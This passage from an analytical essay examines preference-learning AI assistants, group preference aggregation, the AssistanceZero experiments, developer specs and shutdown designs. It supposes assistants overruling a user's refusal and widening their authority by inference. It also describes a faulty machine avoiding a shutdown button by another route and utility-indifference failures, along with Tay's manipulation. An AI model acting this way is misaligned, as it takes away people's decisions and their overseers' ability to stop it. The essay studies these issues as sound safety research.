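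The comparison is unfair to the defence in one respect, because participants in these experiments put a price on giving up a choice before they had made it. None of them said "no" and then watched someone go ahead anyway, which most people would mind much more. The experiments don't show how much more, so a developer would have to guess or let the assistant learn it from Mara.

Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that she minds a lot (λ = 15) or hardly at all (λ = 1). Its average estimate of λ is 8, so it respects her refusal. Over the next week she lets it choose a recipe, rebook a train and cancel a subscription without consulting her. The assistant assumes that someone who minds a lot would allow each of these with probability 0.6, and someone who hardly minds with probability 0.9. Its estimate of λ falls to about 5.3 after the second decision and 4.2 after the third, at which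 point it would enrol her in the course against her will.

Mara hasn't changed her mind. She let the assistant handle some chores, and from that it drew a conclusion about a year of her life. A better model would estimate λ separately for different kinds of decision, which fits what Wheeler and colleagues found. Someone would still have to define those kinds, and a course could count as learning, work or personal finance.

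Asking Mara how much she values control may not help much either. Freundt and colleagues found no relationship between what people would pay to choose and their answers to standard questionnaires, including one on the desire for control. Mara might describe herself as fiercely independent but give up little to choose her own lottery, or the reverse.

The assistant could make a worse mistake if its developers never thought of λ. More than half the participants in that study would pay to choose between two lotteries they valued equally. A model that leaves out the value of deciding would attribute these payments to carelessness, assume a higher error rate, and so give people's decisions less weight *because* they care about making them. This is the same missing-feature problem as with the coffee machine that treated 99 orders for medium as mistakes.

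λ may also change over time. *Autonomy by Design* argues that AI decision support can affect both people's skill in a field and their capacity to form their own values in it. If Mara lets the assistant plan her education for five years, she may become worse at planning it and care less about who does. The assistant would then be right to lower its estimate of λ, which would leave her with less protection than when she started. Russell's refusal to tie shoelaces is meant to address this sort of decline. An assistant aiming at idealized preferences could also discount λ by deciding that a calmer Mara wouldn't insist on having her way. This is the appeal to a "real" self that worried Berlin.

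### Rights and weights

Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, raises a Kantian objection to Russell's proposal that would apply even if the assistant estimated λ perfectly. The objection is that a machine built to satisfy preferences treats a person's choice as a means to her good, when it ought to respect her will first. On this view, the decision is Mara's whether or not she would be unhappy if the assistant overruled her.

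The difference is clearest when someone has a poor reason for her choice. Suppose Mara refuses because the course starts on the thirteenth of the month. The assistant learns this and reasonably concludes that her refusal has nothing to do with whether she would benefit. Its confidence stays at 0.99 and enrolment is still worth 9.7, so λ now has to exceed 9.7, rather than 5.2, to protect her. She therefore has to care more about control to keep it when her reason is worse. But if people have a right to decide, they may turn down a job, a marriage or an operation for silly reasons. Others may tell them so, and the refusal still counts as much as a wise one would.

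One reply is to make the weight very large. The course can't be worth more than 10 to Mara, so any λ above 10 secures her refusal whatever the assistant believes. This works well for a decision with known stakes. If a good course were worth 100, though, enrolling her after an ordinary refusal would be worth about 81, and a λ of 10 would do nothing. Designers could raise λ until it outweighed any benefit the assistant might ever expect. But if the assistant is still learning λ, evidence can bring it down again, and if it isn't, the designers have written a rule that her decision binds. (They could also rank deference above every other goal, so that no benefit outweighs it.)

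Defenders can also point out that people trade control away all the time. Some participants paid to be rid of it, and most of us let a pharmacist or a pilot decide things for us. This does show that many people will give up control on some terms, but not that somebody else may set those terms. If a neighbour drives off in Mara's car and leaves what he thinks it is worth to her in the letterbox, he hasn't bought it, even if he got the figure exactly right, because she never agreed to sell. In all of the delegation experiments, the participants themselves decided what to give up, whereas an assistant that subtracts λ and enrols Mara anyway makes that decision for her.

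The most awkward reply to believers in rights is that rights have limits too. Few people would want an assistant to respect Mara's refusal to evacuate when it knows the building is on fire and she thinks the alarm is a drill. A right that gives way above some level of harm looks rather like a large λ, and in a single case the two can lead to the same act. But the fire is an exception because Mara's life is in danger and she is mistaken about a plain fact. The exception doesn't extend to every large benefit, such as a very good course.

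In ordinary use the two designs would mostly be indistinguishable:

| Case | Assistant that weighs a learned λ | Assistant bound by Mara's right to decide |
|---|---|---|
| She has told it to renew her train pass without asking | Renews it | Renews it |
| She refuses the course, and it knows she hates interference | Accepts | Accepts |
| She refuses to leave a burning building | Calls for help | Calls for help, if the right has an exception for danger to life |
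| She refuses the course, and her habits suggest she wouldn't mind much | Enrols her | Accepts |
| She asks it to run her whole diary | May refuse, to protect her autonomy in the long run | Runs it until she takes the diary back |

The last row shows that the learned preference isn't always the weaker protection. An assistant that cares about Mara's autonomy as an outcome may protect it from her own laziness, and she might be grateful later. But it would do so by refusing a request about her own diary, and a right to decide includes the freedom to let someone else decide.

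If the assistant has λ wrong, Mara may not find out until it overrules her, and the assistant then treats her complaint as more data for its estimate. With a right, she can read the exceptions before she refuses anything and argue for different ones if they are wrong.

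## Who is the source of values when people disagree?

A right to decide protects Mara while the decision is hers alone. Suppose she and two friends, Noor and Tom, want to take an evening course together and ask a shared assistant to book it. The assistant has to estimate what each of them wants and then combine the three estimates into one booking. Watching the friends may help with the estimates, but it won't give the assistant a rule for combining them, because each friend's behaviour shows only what that friend wants, not how much the other two should count.

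### A majority that goes in circles

Suppose the assistant knows exactly how each friend would score the courses out of 10:

| | Spanish | Pottery | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Noor | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Tom | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Mara and Tom prefer Spanish to pottery. Mara and Noor prefer pottery to cooking. Noor and Tom prefer cooking to Spanish. This is a *majority cycle*. Whichever course the assistant books, two of the three friends would prefer the same alternative. If they vote on two courses and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes picks the course.

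Votes ignore how strongly people feel. The assistant could use the scores instead, but it would still need a rule:

| Rule | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total score | Spanish | 16, against 14 for pottery and 12 for cooking |
| Best result for the least happy friend | Pottery | 3, against 1 for Spanish and 0 for cooking |
| Most friends scoring it 6 or more | Cooking | Two friends, against one for each of the others |

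Each rule is reasonable, and each picks a different friend's favourite. The friends' preferences are the same in every row, so the choice of rule determines the winner.

Adding up scores also assumes that a point means the same for everyone. A wrong β can therefore change the result in a group, though it was harmless for Milli and colleagues' maximum-likelihood robot with one user. If the assistant thinks Noor chooses twice as carelessly as she does, it will double its estimate of her scores. The totals then become 21 for pottery, 18 for cooking and 17 for Spanish.

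### Why people would mislead the machine

A *multi-principal assistance game* is an assistance game in which one robot serves several people. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, give each of N people a private reward function and the robot the objective

R* = W(R₁, …, R_N)

The designers choose W, a *social welfare function* that turns many rewards into one. It might add them up or take the lowest, as the top two rules in the table do.

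The robot and each person no longer share a payoff. The robot maximizes W while Noor wants the best result for herself, and she can sometimes get it by misrepresenting what she likes. A procedure is *straightforward* if everyone has a way of acting that serves them best whatever the others do. To find out when this is possible, Fickinger and colleagues split a person's payoff into two parts:

U = α × (value of her own demonstration) + (1 − α) × (value of what the robot then does)

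When α is small, people care mainly about what the robot does later, and a voting theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 also applies. Without randomness, the only straightforward procedures either allow only two outcomes or let one person dictate the result. Adding randomness allows only lotteries over procedures of roughly these kinds.

A second paper from the same year, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), works out how a person would mislead the robot. A common method of learning from several people fits the robot's behaviour to the average of what they did. To move the average to her own ideal, a person should demonstrate

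N × (her ideal) − (sum of the others' demonstrations)

Suppose a robot sets an office thermostat to the average of three demonstrated temperatures. Two people demonstrate 18°C. The third wants 20°C, and she can get it by demonstrating 24°C, because the average of 18, 18 and 24 is 20. Fickinger and colleagues see similar exaggeration in the case of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its users. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments, partly by sending it extreme messages.

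Lying about one's preferences doesn't always help. In a small simulated grid world, a person did best by being honest when the other person's tastes overlapped with hers, and by distorting her route when their tastes had nothing in common. Some rules for combining preferences also remove the incentive to lie. If the thermostat used the middle temperature instead of the average, the third person could demonstrate 40°C without changing the setting. But this only works if everyone has one ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it, and Fickinger and colleagues think most real tasks aren't like that.

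### Making a lie cost something

Their remedy is to give demonstrations real consequences for the people who make them. Suppose the assistant asks each friend to name a course and books the one with the most votes, drawing lots if there is a tie. If all three are honest, the draw is worth 14/3, or about 4.7, to each of them. Noor can do better by naming cooking, which then wins and gives her 6. Tom can get 5 by naming Spanish. (If both try this, Spanish wins and Noor ends up with 1.)

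Suppose each friend must first spend time alone on the course they name, and that this trial matters to them as much as the booking. Tom would lose 1 point in the trial to gain about 0.3 in the booking, so he tells the truth. Noor would lose 1 to gain about 1.3, so she still lies and names cooking. She has no reason to lie once the trial matters more than 4/3 times as much as the booking.

Fickinger and colleagues calculate that, for this voting system with three people and three options, the share of possible preferences that let someone gain by lying falls from a third to a ninth when the demonstration matters as much as the result. If the demonstration matters enough, every procedure becomes straightforward. This approach suits tasks that people can carry out themselves, such as operating a robot in turns. It is hard to see how it would work for a city's tax policy, which nobody can try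 out alone.

The friends' favourites produce a three-way tie, so even honest first choices don't show the robot that Spanish has the highest total. Fickinger and colleagues therefore have the robot refuse when a person makes the same choice again, so that she has to show what she likes next best. This gives people a reason to reveal their true rankings. With M options, though, the best possible total can still exceed what the robot achieves by a factor on the order of √(M log M).

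Shared control of this kind gives people real power for a while, but its purpose is to help the robot learn their preferences. Once the robot has learned enough, it acts on W, which none of them chose.

### Combining the volitions of humankind

Coherent extrapolated volition starts from what each person would want on reflection, so it needs a rule for combining those wants across everyone alive. Yudkowsky considers how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people share it, so a minor, muddled preference shared by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Where people's volitions don't agree, a machine following this approach should not intervene. In Arbital's example, people all want to avoid being destroyed by a paperclip-making machine but disagree about pizza toppings, so the machine following their volitions should prevent the destruction and let them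 choose their own pizza. By the same reasoning, it would leave the three friends to pick their own course.

Someone also has to decide whose volitions count. The proposal includes everyone now living, partly because people might agree on such a simple boundary. A commenter on Arbital lists several alternatives, such as counting everyone who has ever lived, counting future generations, or weighting people by their present influence. Yudkowsky accepts that programmers can't avoid such choices, since handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision.

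He considers acting on each person's volition separately, which would avoid what he calls a tyranny of the extrapolated majority. He rejects this as a starting point because separate volitions could not rewrite the rules for how they interact, so the programmers would have to get those rules right the first time. A collective process could still switch to an individual one later.

Arbital adds a check by the extrapolated volitions of the project's contributors, weighted by contribution, which approve or reject what everyone's volitions would produce. If they reject it, the machine tries again, leaving out the parts of people's volitions that would disregard everyone else if they had the power. If that fails too, the machine shuts down. The contributors themselves don't hold this power to reject the output.

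### Cederborg's objection

To settle disagreements, Arbital borrows a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom devised for weighing rival ethical theories. Each person has a delegate in an imaginary parliament, and a delegate who cares intensely about one issue can use most of their influence on it. A small group that strongly opposed cruelty to animals could then prevent it if most others hardly cared.

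Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, points out that the same feature gives enormous power to people who want to hurt others. The delegates have to bargain as though a random draw would settle the vote. Without that assumption, a bare majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else. But suppose 1% of people sincerely want the rest to suffer, and can impose a loss of 100 using resources that would otherwise bring a gain of 1. For everyone else, the imagined draw is worth

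0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The other delegates would do better to accept a bargain that left them with nothing than to risk the fanatics doing their worst, so the fanatics could claim everything. In Cederborg's example, most delegates vote for the people they represent to be terribly punished, to escape a small imagined chance of a worse punishment.

In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to bargain from an imagined random draw. Cederborg's objection also applies without the draw. If a machine does what a group of billions wants, an individual, whom he calls Steve, has effectively no influence over which preferences about Steve it adopts, whatever the combining rule. Cederborg proposes that the machine ignore any preference about Steve unless that preference expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the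 machine counting it.

That would stop the fanatics but protect Mara less well. If a million people sincerely believed that a year of study would do her good, their preferences would still count because they come from concern for her well-being. Unless the machine asks her, it would also have to estimate whether she "would approve" of counting other preferences.

A commenter on *a problem shared by many different alignment targets* doubts that anyone will build such a machine, because developers would rather align it with their own goals than with everyone's. That may be right, but Steve would still have no more influence than before.

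### A vote and a prediction of one

When a town votes against a new tram line, the result binds because the town followed its procedure, whether or not "no" was the best estimate of what residents wanted. Supporters of the tram can ask for a recount, challenge irregularities in court and campaign for another vote. A computed group preference comes with no such ways to contest it unless someone adds them. If residents protest, the machine can treat the protest as more data, as Mara's assistant did.

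Elections are in some ways poor evidence of people's preferences, because ballots don't record how much voters care and many people don't vote. A machine that estimated every resident's preferences could improve on both, and researchers are already studying the components. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) investigates digital twins, which are language models that represent individual citizens. Using data from an online experiment in Brazil, it tests whether twins can predict people's views on policy proposals they haven't yet evaluated. It also examines how to combine the twins' preferences and how vulnerable the twins are to attack.

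Even accurate twins could get the result wrong. Suppose two sets of twins are about 85% accurate, like the language models that predicted interviewees' attitudes, and that 520 of 1,000 residents want the tram while 480 don't:

| | Supporters misread | Opponents misread | Overall accuracy | Predicted votes for the tram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced errors | 15% | 15% | 85.0% | 514 |
| Lopsided errors | 20% | 10% | 84.8% | 464 |

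The twins approve the tram in one case and reject it in the other, although their accuracy is almost identical. A developer who reported only the match rate would miss the difference. Lopsided errors are a realistic concern. *CrowdLLM* (2025) describes earlier research in which language models produced less diverse collective outcomes in simulated votes, which suggests that they may lose unusual views in particular. It reports that its method improved both diversity and consistency on the same data. It also notes that many systems combine models' choices crudely, by plurality or by letting one model decide.

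*Habermolt* (2026) is about having AI representatives deliberate for people. But people deliberate partly to change one another's minds. If Tom's representative persuades Mara's that cooking is best, Mara still hasn't heard the argument and has no new reason to accept the result. An assistant that passed on Tom's reasons and let Mara reply would help the friends deliberate without doing it for them.

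### Keeping the group in charge

A group that wants authority over a preference-learning assistant has to choose for itself the rule that combines its members' preferences, and be able to revise that rule and reject its output.

People find it hard to agree on a rule once they know what it will produce. Mara would favour the highest total, Noor the best result for the least happy friend, and Tom the number of scores of 6 or more, because each rule selects that person's favourite. They are more likely to agree before the assistant has estimated any scores. Arbital gives a similar example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but could still agree to let a machine work it out by sound methods, especially if it hasn't yet given an answer.

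The friends will also need to revise the rule, since one that suits evening courses may not suit splitting the rent. They can't leave that decision to the assistant, because an assistant that maximizes the total will rate any other rule as worse. They also have to decide who can change the rule. If any one of them can change it alone, that person can dictate the outcome, but if all three must agree, Mara can keep the rule she prefers by refusing every change.

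The power to reject a booking needs limits because of the majority cycle. If any two friends could swap the booked course for one they both preferred, Noor and Tom would replace Spanish with cooking, Mara and Noor would replace cooking with pottery, and Mara and Tom would bring back Spanish. The friends could agree that a majority may cancel a booking but not replace it, or that each booking stands for one term before they choose again. Elected governments follow the second rule, and losers put up with the result partly because it is temporary. Giving several people joint control of a running machine is also a technical problem. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, list "shareable execution control" as a separate research direction.

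Mara holds none of these powers alone. The group could follow its rule and still book her a year of cooking, which she scores at 0. Many constitutions deal with this by not letting the majority decide some matters. The friends could similarly agree that the group picks the course but each of them decides whether to go.

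## What do assistants built so far do?

For years, researchers could only solve assistance games with few possible goals, typically about ten, such as collecting lemons or gemstones in a small grid. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, solved a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and then tested the resulting assistant with real people.

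### Building houses in Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game in which players build things out of blocks. In this version, a person sees the blueprint of a house as transparent blocks laid over the game, but the assistant doesn't see it. Both can move around and place or break blocks in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. The parameter θ is the finished house. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal and lose 1 point for each wrong one.

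The researchers compared eight models of human players for training the assistant. Two assumed that people play almost as well as possible. One of these, which approximated the noisy-rationality formula, had finished 79% of a house after three minutes, when real people had finished 25%. Models that only imitated recorded players predicted single moves well, but their small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. The model the researchers chose combines imitation with planning, and had finished 26% after three minutes. Assistants trained with the two near-rational models did worst when paired with the other models of people. This result comes from only one game and recordings of five people, but it directly tests the kind of assumption that most of the theory relies on, and is evidence against it.

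The researchers had given each recorded player a blueprint, so they knew θ while they watched the behaviour. This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because nobody has to work out what the player wanted from the moves alone. Mara's assistant will never have this advantage, because no one can give Mara a blueprint of her next year.

The planning method extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero knows the rules and can tell who has won. An assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor what its own moves are worth, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to predict both. It doesn't list 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. For each position in the grid, it gives a probability to each of ten block types (one of which is air). The search then scores a pair of moves by averaging over these predictions:

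expected reward = Σ over θ of R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) × P(θ | moves so far)

Suppose the network gives a position a 60% chance of being stone, 30% of wood and 10% of air. Placing stone there is immediately worth 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and placing wood is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The search also looks further ahead and updates its predictions of θ with each simulated move by the person, so it can rate waiting above placing either block.

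PPO, a standard learning method that doesn't plan, failed at this task. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. To make it more active, the researchers tried rewarding it only for its own moves. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. Even with this and other changes, the best PPO assistant built only about 7% of the house.

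Laidlaw and colleagues also compared their assistant with two others trained much as developers train language models. One learned to predict what a builder would do next, as code-completion tools do. The other received further training to imitate an expert human helper. The table gives the results with a simulated builder.

| Assistant | Builder's actions per house | Share of house built by the assistant |
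|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's next move | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| Plays the assistance game | 179 | 26.0% |

In the study with people, 16 participants each built the same house five times. The first build was for practice. They then built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying orders, and weren't told which assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's 1.7 and the human expert's 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. The sample is small, but the ratings differ by a lot, and each participant tried every assistant.

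### What nobody could refuse

Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and after the player broke a single block, it inferred the right height and removed the rest of the excess. Treating a person's action as evidence worked here as defenders of the approach hope, because the player didn't have to remove the other blocks herself.

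The player had no way to make the correction binding, though. The player and the assistant couldn't send each other messages, and the game had no off switch or veto. If the player broke a block and the assistant still estimated that it probably belonged there, the assistant could put it back. This should be rare if the assistant models the player well, but the study did not measure how often it happened.

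The game also contained nothing for a person and her assistant to disagree about, because the blueprint settled what each participant was supposed to want. A participant's decisions could differ from her preferences only by mistake. She couldn't change her mind about the house, or want something that the assistant had good reason to think was bad for her.

Mistakes were also easy to undo. Misplacing a block loses 1 point and removing it earns the point back, so a repaired mistake loses only time. Under those conditions, an assistant can reasonably act on a guess that is 60% likely to be right. Mara's case is different because she would not get her year back if the assistant guessed wrong.

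The reward also doesn't depend on who lays the blocks. Many people play Minecraft because they like building, and they might find an assistant that does a quarter of the work a nuisance. The reward has no λ for this, so an assistant that took over more of the house from such a player would score no worse. The study does show that a machine can infer a complicated goal from a few actions and be useful to real people, which many researchers had doubted was practical, but it doesn't test whether the machine would defer to them.

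### Algorithms with a guarantee

AssistanceZero works well in experiments but has no proof that it plays as well as possible. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with such a proof, for a much simpler kind of game that the players repeat many times.

In each round, the person learns her preference θ for that round and takes one action. The assistant sees the action, but not θ, and takes one action in reply. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. Over many rounds, they have to develop something like a shared code, so that the assistant can tell from each of her actions what to do.

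Finding the best code is hard because there are so many. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10¹⁰ ways for the person to act on her preferences and 10¹⁰ ways for the assistant to respond, which makes 10²⁰ combinations. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues exploit the fact that these codes have diminishing returns. If S is a set of pairs, each matching a human action with the assistant's response, its value to someone with preference θ is the best reward available in it:

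V(S) = max over (aᴴ, aᴿ) in S of r(aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

Each additional pair adds less as the set grows, and mathematicians already have efficient methods for problems of this form. The methods don't find the best code, but they come within a known fraction of it. The proof measures the players' shortfall, or regret:

regret = (1 − 1/e) × (reward of the best fixed code) − (reward earned)

The fraction 1 − 1/e is about 0.63, so if the best fixed code would earn 0.9 per round, the players are guaranteed to eventually average at least about 0.57. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall per round shrinks as 1/T^(1/4) over T rounds, or as 1/√T if the players agree beforehand on how a string of her actions will announce a new code. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists think unlikely.

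The conditions on the guarantee matter more for Mara than the fraction. The guarantee covers a pair of algorithms, and she would have to run one of them, recalculating a joint plan for both players from all her past preferences. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, which the original assistance game doesn't allow, so it would need an accurate score for how each of its actions turned out for her. Her preferences may change from round to round but mustn't depend on what happened in earlier rounds, so a year's course that changes what she wants would break this condition. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what the players can learn when preferences can depend on earlier rounds.

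They leave open the case of a long interaction under one lasting preference, which is closer to Mara's, and the case in which the assistant also has private information. In every round, she acts, the assistant responds, and the round ends, so she can't respond to what it did until the next round, when θ may be different.

### Assistants trained on ratings

The assistants most people use are language models, and they don't play assistance games. Developers train them partly on people's comparisons of answers, which rewards behaviour that raters like. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this gives a model little incentive to remain uncertain about what a user wants. Raters compare conversations that differ only in the last message, and a question can look like a poor reply.

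Suppose a user asks an assistant to draft an application for "the design course", and there are two. If it guesses, it has a 60% chance of choosing the right one, and raters give a right guess 9 out of 10 and a wrong one 3. The average is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6. If raters give a clarifying question 5, because it hasn't produced anything yet, training favours the guess. Over the whole conversation the question might have led to an answer worth 9, or 8 after subtracting something for the delay, so a method that scored complete conversations would favour asking. (The scores are invented, but the argument needs only a gap of this kind.)

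The ratings also come from the developer's raters, not the user. An assistant trained on them may have learned what pleases people in general, and raters can mistake a bad answer for a good one. In an assistance game, by contrast, the payoff depends on the person's true goal, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling her.

A deeper difference is that designers specify how the robot in the off-switch game reasons, whereas nobody writes the reasoning of a language model. Training searches an enormous range of possible programs for one that behaves well on the training examples, and many different programs would behave identically on those examples. Suppose three assistants all accept Mara's refusals during training. The first is uncertain what she wants and takes her answer as evidence. The second has learned a habit of giving way whenever someone says "no", and the third gives way because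 pushy answers got poor ratings. They may behave quite differently once they are 99% sure that she is wrong, or when nobody is rating them.

So Russell's argument for deference doesn't automatically apply to such a system, because the program may have no uncertainty about preferences. Yudkowsky's argument that deference will end doesn't automatically apply either, because an assistant that defers from habit has no calculation that would make it stop as its confidence grows. Developers can test for the habit, but only in situations they think to try.

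Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to train a language model on an assistance game. Chat messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would replace θ. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would see only the conversation, which would give it a reason to ask questions. Because of the final judgment, it would not benefit from tricking the user into thinking the task was done.

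The developers have not built this yet. If they did, the judge's verdict would decide what counted as good during training. If a simulated user changed her mind halfway and said "stop", the assistant could ignore her without penalty as long as the judge still found that the final result matched the description. To prevent this, the developers would have to write her right to stop into the tasks.

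### What the developers ask for

Ratings leave much unspecified, so developers also write down how they want their models to behave. These documents are a good place to see which target a company has chosen, from literal instructions to idealized preferences.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Claude's Constitution* on January 21, 2026, and uses it in training. It tells the model to attend to what users are asking for, the goals behind the request, the standards they would take for granted, their right to make their own decisions, and their wellbeing. For example, someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new content. Someone who asks for one bug to be fixed probably wants to hear about any others, but may not want them fixed.

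Anthropic also says the model shouldn't make too many assumptions about "what the user “really” wants beyond what is reasonable", and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way the model thinks is wrong, the model can say so but should then try to fix it the user's way. By that standard, an assistant that was 99% sure about the course could tell Mara she was making a mistake, but wouldn't enroll her.

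Other passages of the constitution go further. The model should give weight to users' long-term flourishing, and it may encourage only the kind of reliance "a person would endorse on reflection". This standard applies an idealized preference to an assistant people use every day. (Joe Carlsmith, whose doubts about idealized values came up earlier, wrote significant parts of the constitution.) Its purpose is narrow, to stop the model from making people depend on it, and the constitution rejects both paternalism and flattery. Still, the model has to judge what a user would endorse, and the user may disagree.

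The constitution refers to a user's *right* to decide about her own life, but it lists this right beside her wellbeing and asks the model to balance the listed items appropriately. If the right is one weight among several, a large enough benefit could outweigh it, as it could outweigh λ. The bug example suggests that the right is firmer than that. Anthropic admits that how much latitude to give users is a difficult question, and the constitution doesn't fully settle it.

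OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a corresponding document called the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The version of October 27, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) treats misunderstood goals as a category of risk and gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and finds that the assistant has deleted all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This differs slightly in emphasis from Anthropic's rule, because a request can seem clear and still lead to an action that would be disastrous if the assistant had misread it.

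The two companies describe autonomy in similar terms. OpenAI said of an earlier version of its Model Spec that its models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" without steering them towards an agenda. The October version addressed long-term interests by adding a section on supporting people's ties to the wider world. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the section discourages behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. It has "root" status, which means that nobody can override it in a conversation, including a user who would like to depend on the assistant for company. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since then, on December 18, 2025 and August 18, 2026, and its notes on those revisions list no change to the passages on intent.

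Both companies also rank whose instructions take priority. OpenAI puts its own root rules first, followed by system, developer and user instructions. Anthropic generally gives itself the most trust, then the businesses that build products on its models, then users, although users have some protections that businesses can't remove. If Mara used a college's app built on one of these models, the college could restrict the assistant to its own courses. She could still reject any of them, but the assistant wouldn't suggest courses from anywhere else.

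These documents record intentions, and Anthropic warns that the model's behaviour may not always match them. Commercial pressure can also work against these intentions. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it advertised that the model delivered what users asked for "with less back and forth". Asking fewer questions helps users if the assistant guesses well, as the off-switch models that attach a burden to each question predict. As a compromise between asking and assuming, GPT-5.4 can show its plan at the start, so that a user can redirect it while it works. She can then influence the work without having to answer questions, but if she isn't watching, the plan goes ahead on the model's assumptions.

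### Overruling someone and exceeding one's authority

An assistant can act without a person's permission for reasons unrelated to any theory of what she wants. If Mara asks what a course costs and the assistant enrols her while it is on the website, it has exceeded its authorized scope, even if she would have said yes. It hasn't overruled her, because she hadn't made a decision. But if she says "no" and the assistant enrols her because it has decided that she was tired, it has overridden her through inference.

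In the desktop example, the assistant misread an instruction, and a better estimate of what the user meant would have saved the files. Better estimates would not necessarily keep an assistant within its scope, because it could know exactly what Mara wants and still get it for her by using a password she never gave the assistant. Exceeding scope is easier to detect than an override. An auditor can compare a log of the assistant's actions with a list of what Mara allowed, without any model of her preferences. To find an override, the auditor also needs to know what she decided and why the assistant acted against it.

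OpenAI added a rule about scope to the Model Spec on September 12, 2025, as its models began to take actions in the world. The release notes compare the assistant to a consultant working under an agreed statement of work, who may act only within the actions, subgoals and costs the client has accepted. The assistant should also prefer reversible actions, and minimize and disclose any it can't undo.

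If a model broke this rule in testing, that alone wouldn't show that it had put its own view of what users really wanted above their instructions, so it would be a mistake to count the failure as preference learning gone wrong.

The two faults can still occur together, because OpenAI's rule allows "explicit or implicit agreement" from the user. Some implicit agreement is unavoidable. A person who asks for a train ticket has agreed to let the assistant open the railway's website, and would be annoyed if it asked. But an assistant has to infer implicit agreement from the user's behaviour. Because Mara has let it handle some chores, it might conclude that she has agreed to let it handle enrolments too. It would then overrule her while appearing to stay within its scope, because it had already widened that scope by inference. Dias Ferreira's proposal rules this out by letting an assistant's authority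 grow only through explicit approval, but the assistant would have to ask more questions. A middle course would be to accept implicit agreement for actions that Mara can easily undo, and to require explicit agreement for the rest.

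## Which designs leave the last word with people?

If an assistant needs Mara's explicit approval to widen its authority, her answer determines what it may do, however certain its estimate of what she wants. Several other designs also aim to make a person's decision binding regardless of the machine's estimate. The simplest is a program that stops when ordered to.

### A stop order in the code

In Carey's game, one machine in ten has a sign error in its reward function and takes a risky action whatever anyone tells it. Carey adds a shutdown option that the person can use after the machine has started towards the risky action but before it does any harm. A faulty machine would otherwise ignore the order, so Carey hard-codes the machine to shut down when the person orders it to, regardless of its reward estimate.

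Suppose the person always orders the safe action, and then orders a shutdown if the machine heads for the risky one anyway. Nine machines in ten earn her 1 and the faulty one stops at 0, so she gets 0.9 on average. She does better still if she orders the risky action whenever θ is 0, since it is then worth 2. Without the override, her best orders were worth −1.05. The override replaces the loss of 50 in that calculation with 0:

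0.9 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) + 0.1 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.45

All of this assumes that the machine has to pass the button. If another route leads to the risky action, the faulty machine takes it, because people sometimes give orders by mistake and the only sure way to avoid a shutdown is to avoid the button. The game is then a losing one again. Mara's assistant would have an easier way to avoid her veto. Even if it has to drop any plan she rejects, it can carry out the plan before she hears of it.

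Designers could reward the machine for accepting a shutdown, but the right size of reward is hard to set. In one of Carey's examples, a large reward leads sound machines as well as faulty ones to shut down, so none of them does any work. Carey also tries a simple version of Stuart Armstrong's *utility indifference*, in which a machine that has reached the button gets as much reward for shutting down as it expected to get by carrying on. This works if a detour to disable the button would slightly lower the machine's reward, but the machine takes the detour if it would slightly raise the reward, perhaps because the button's parts have some other use. Designers could try to keep the machine exactly indifferent at all times, but it would then have no reason to prefer one action to another, and if the person broke every tie, the machine would hardly decide anything itself.

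Carey would rather have shutdown depend on one small module that engineers can verify, so that it works even if they made large mistakes elsewhere. The rest of the machine would also need an incentive not to interfere with the module. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

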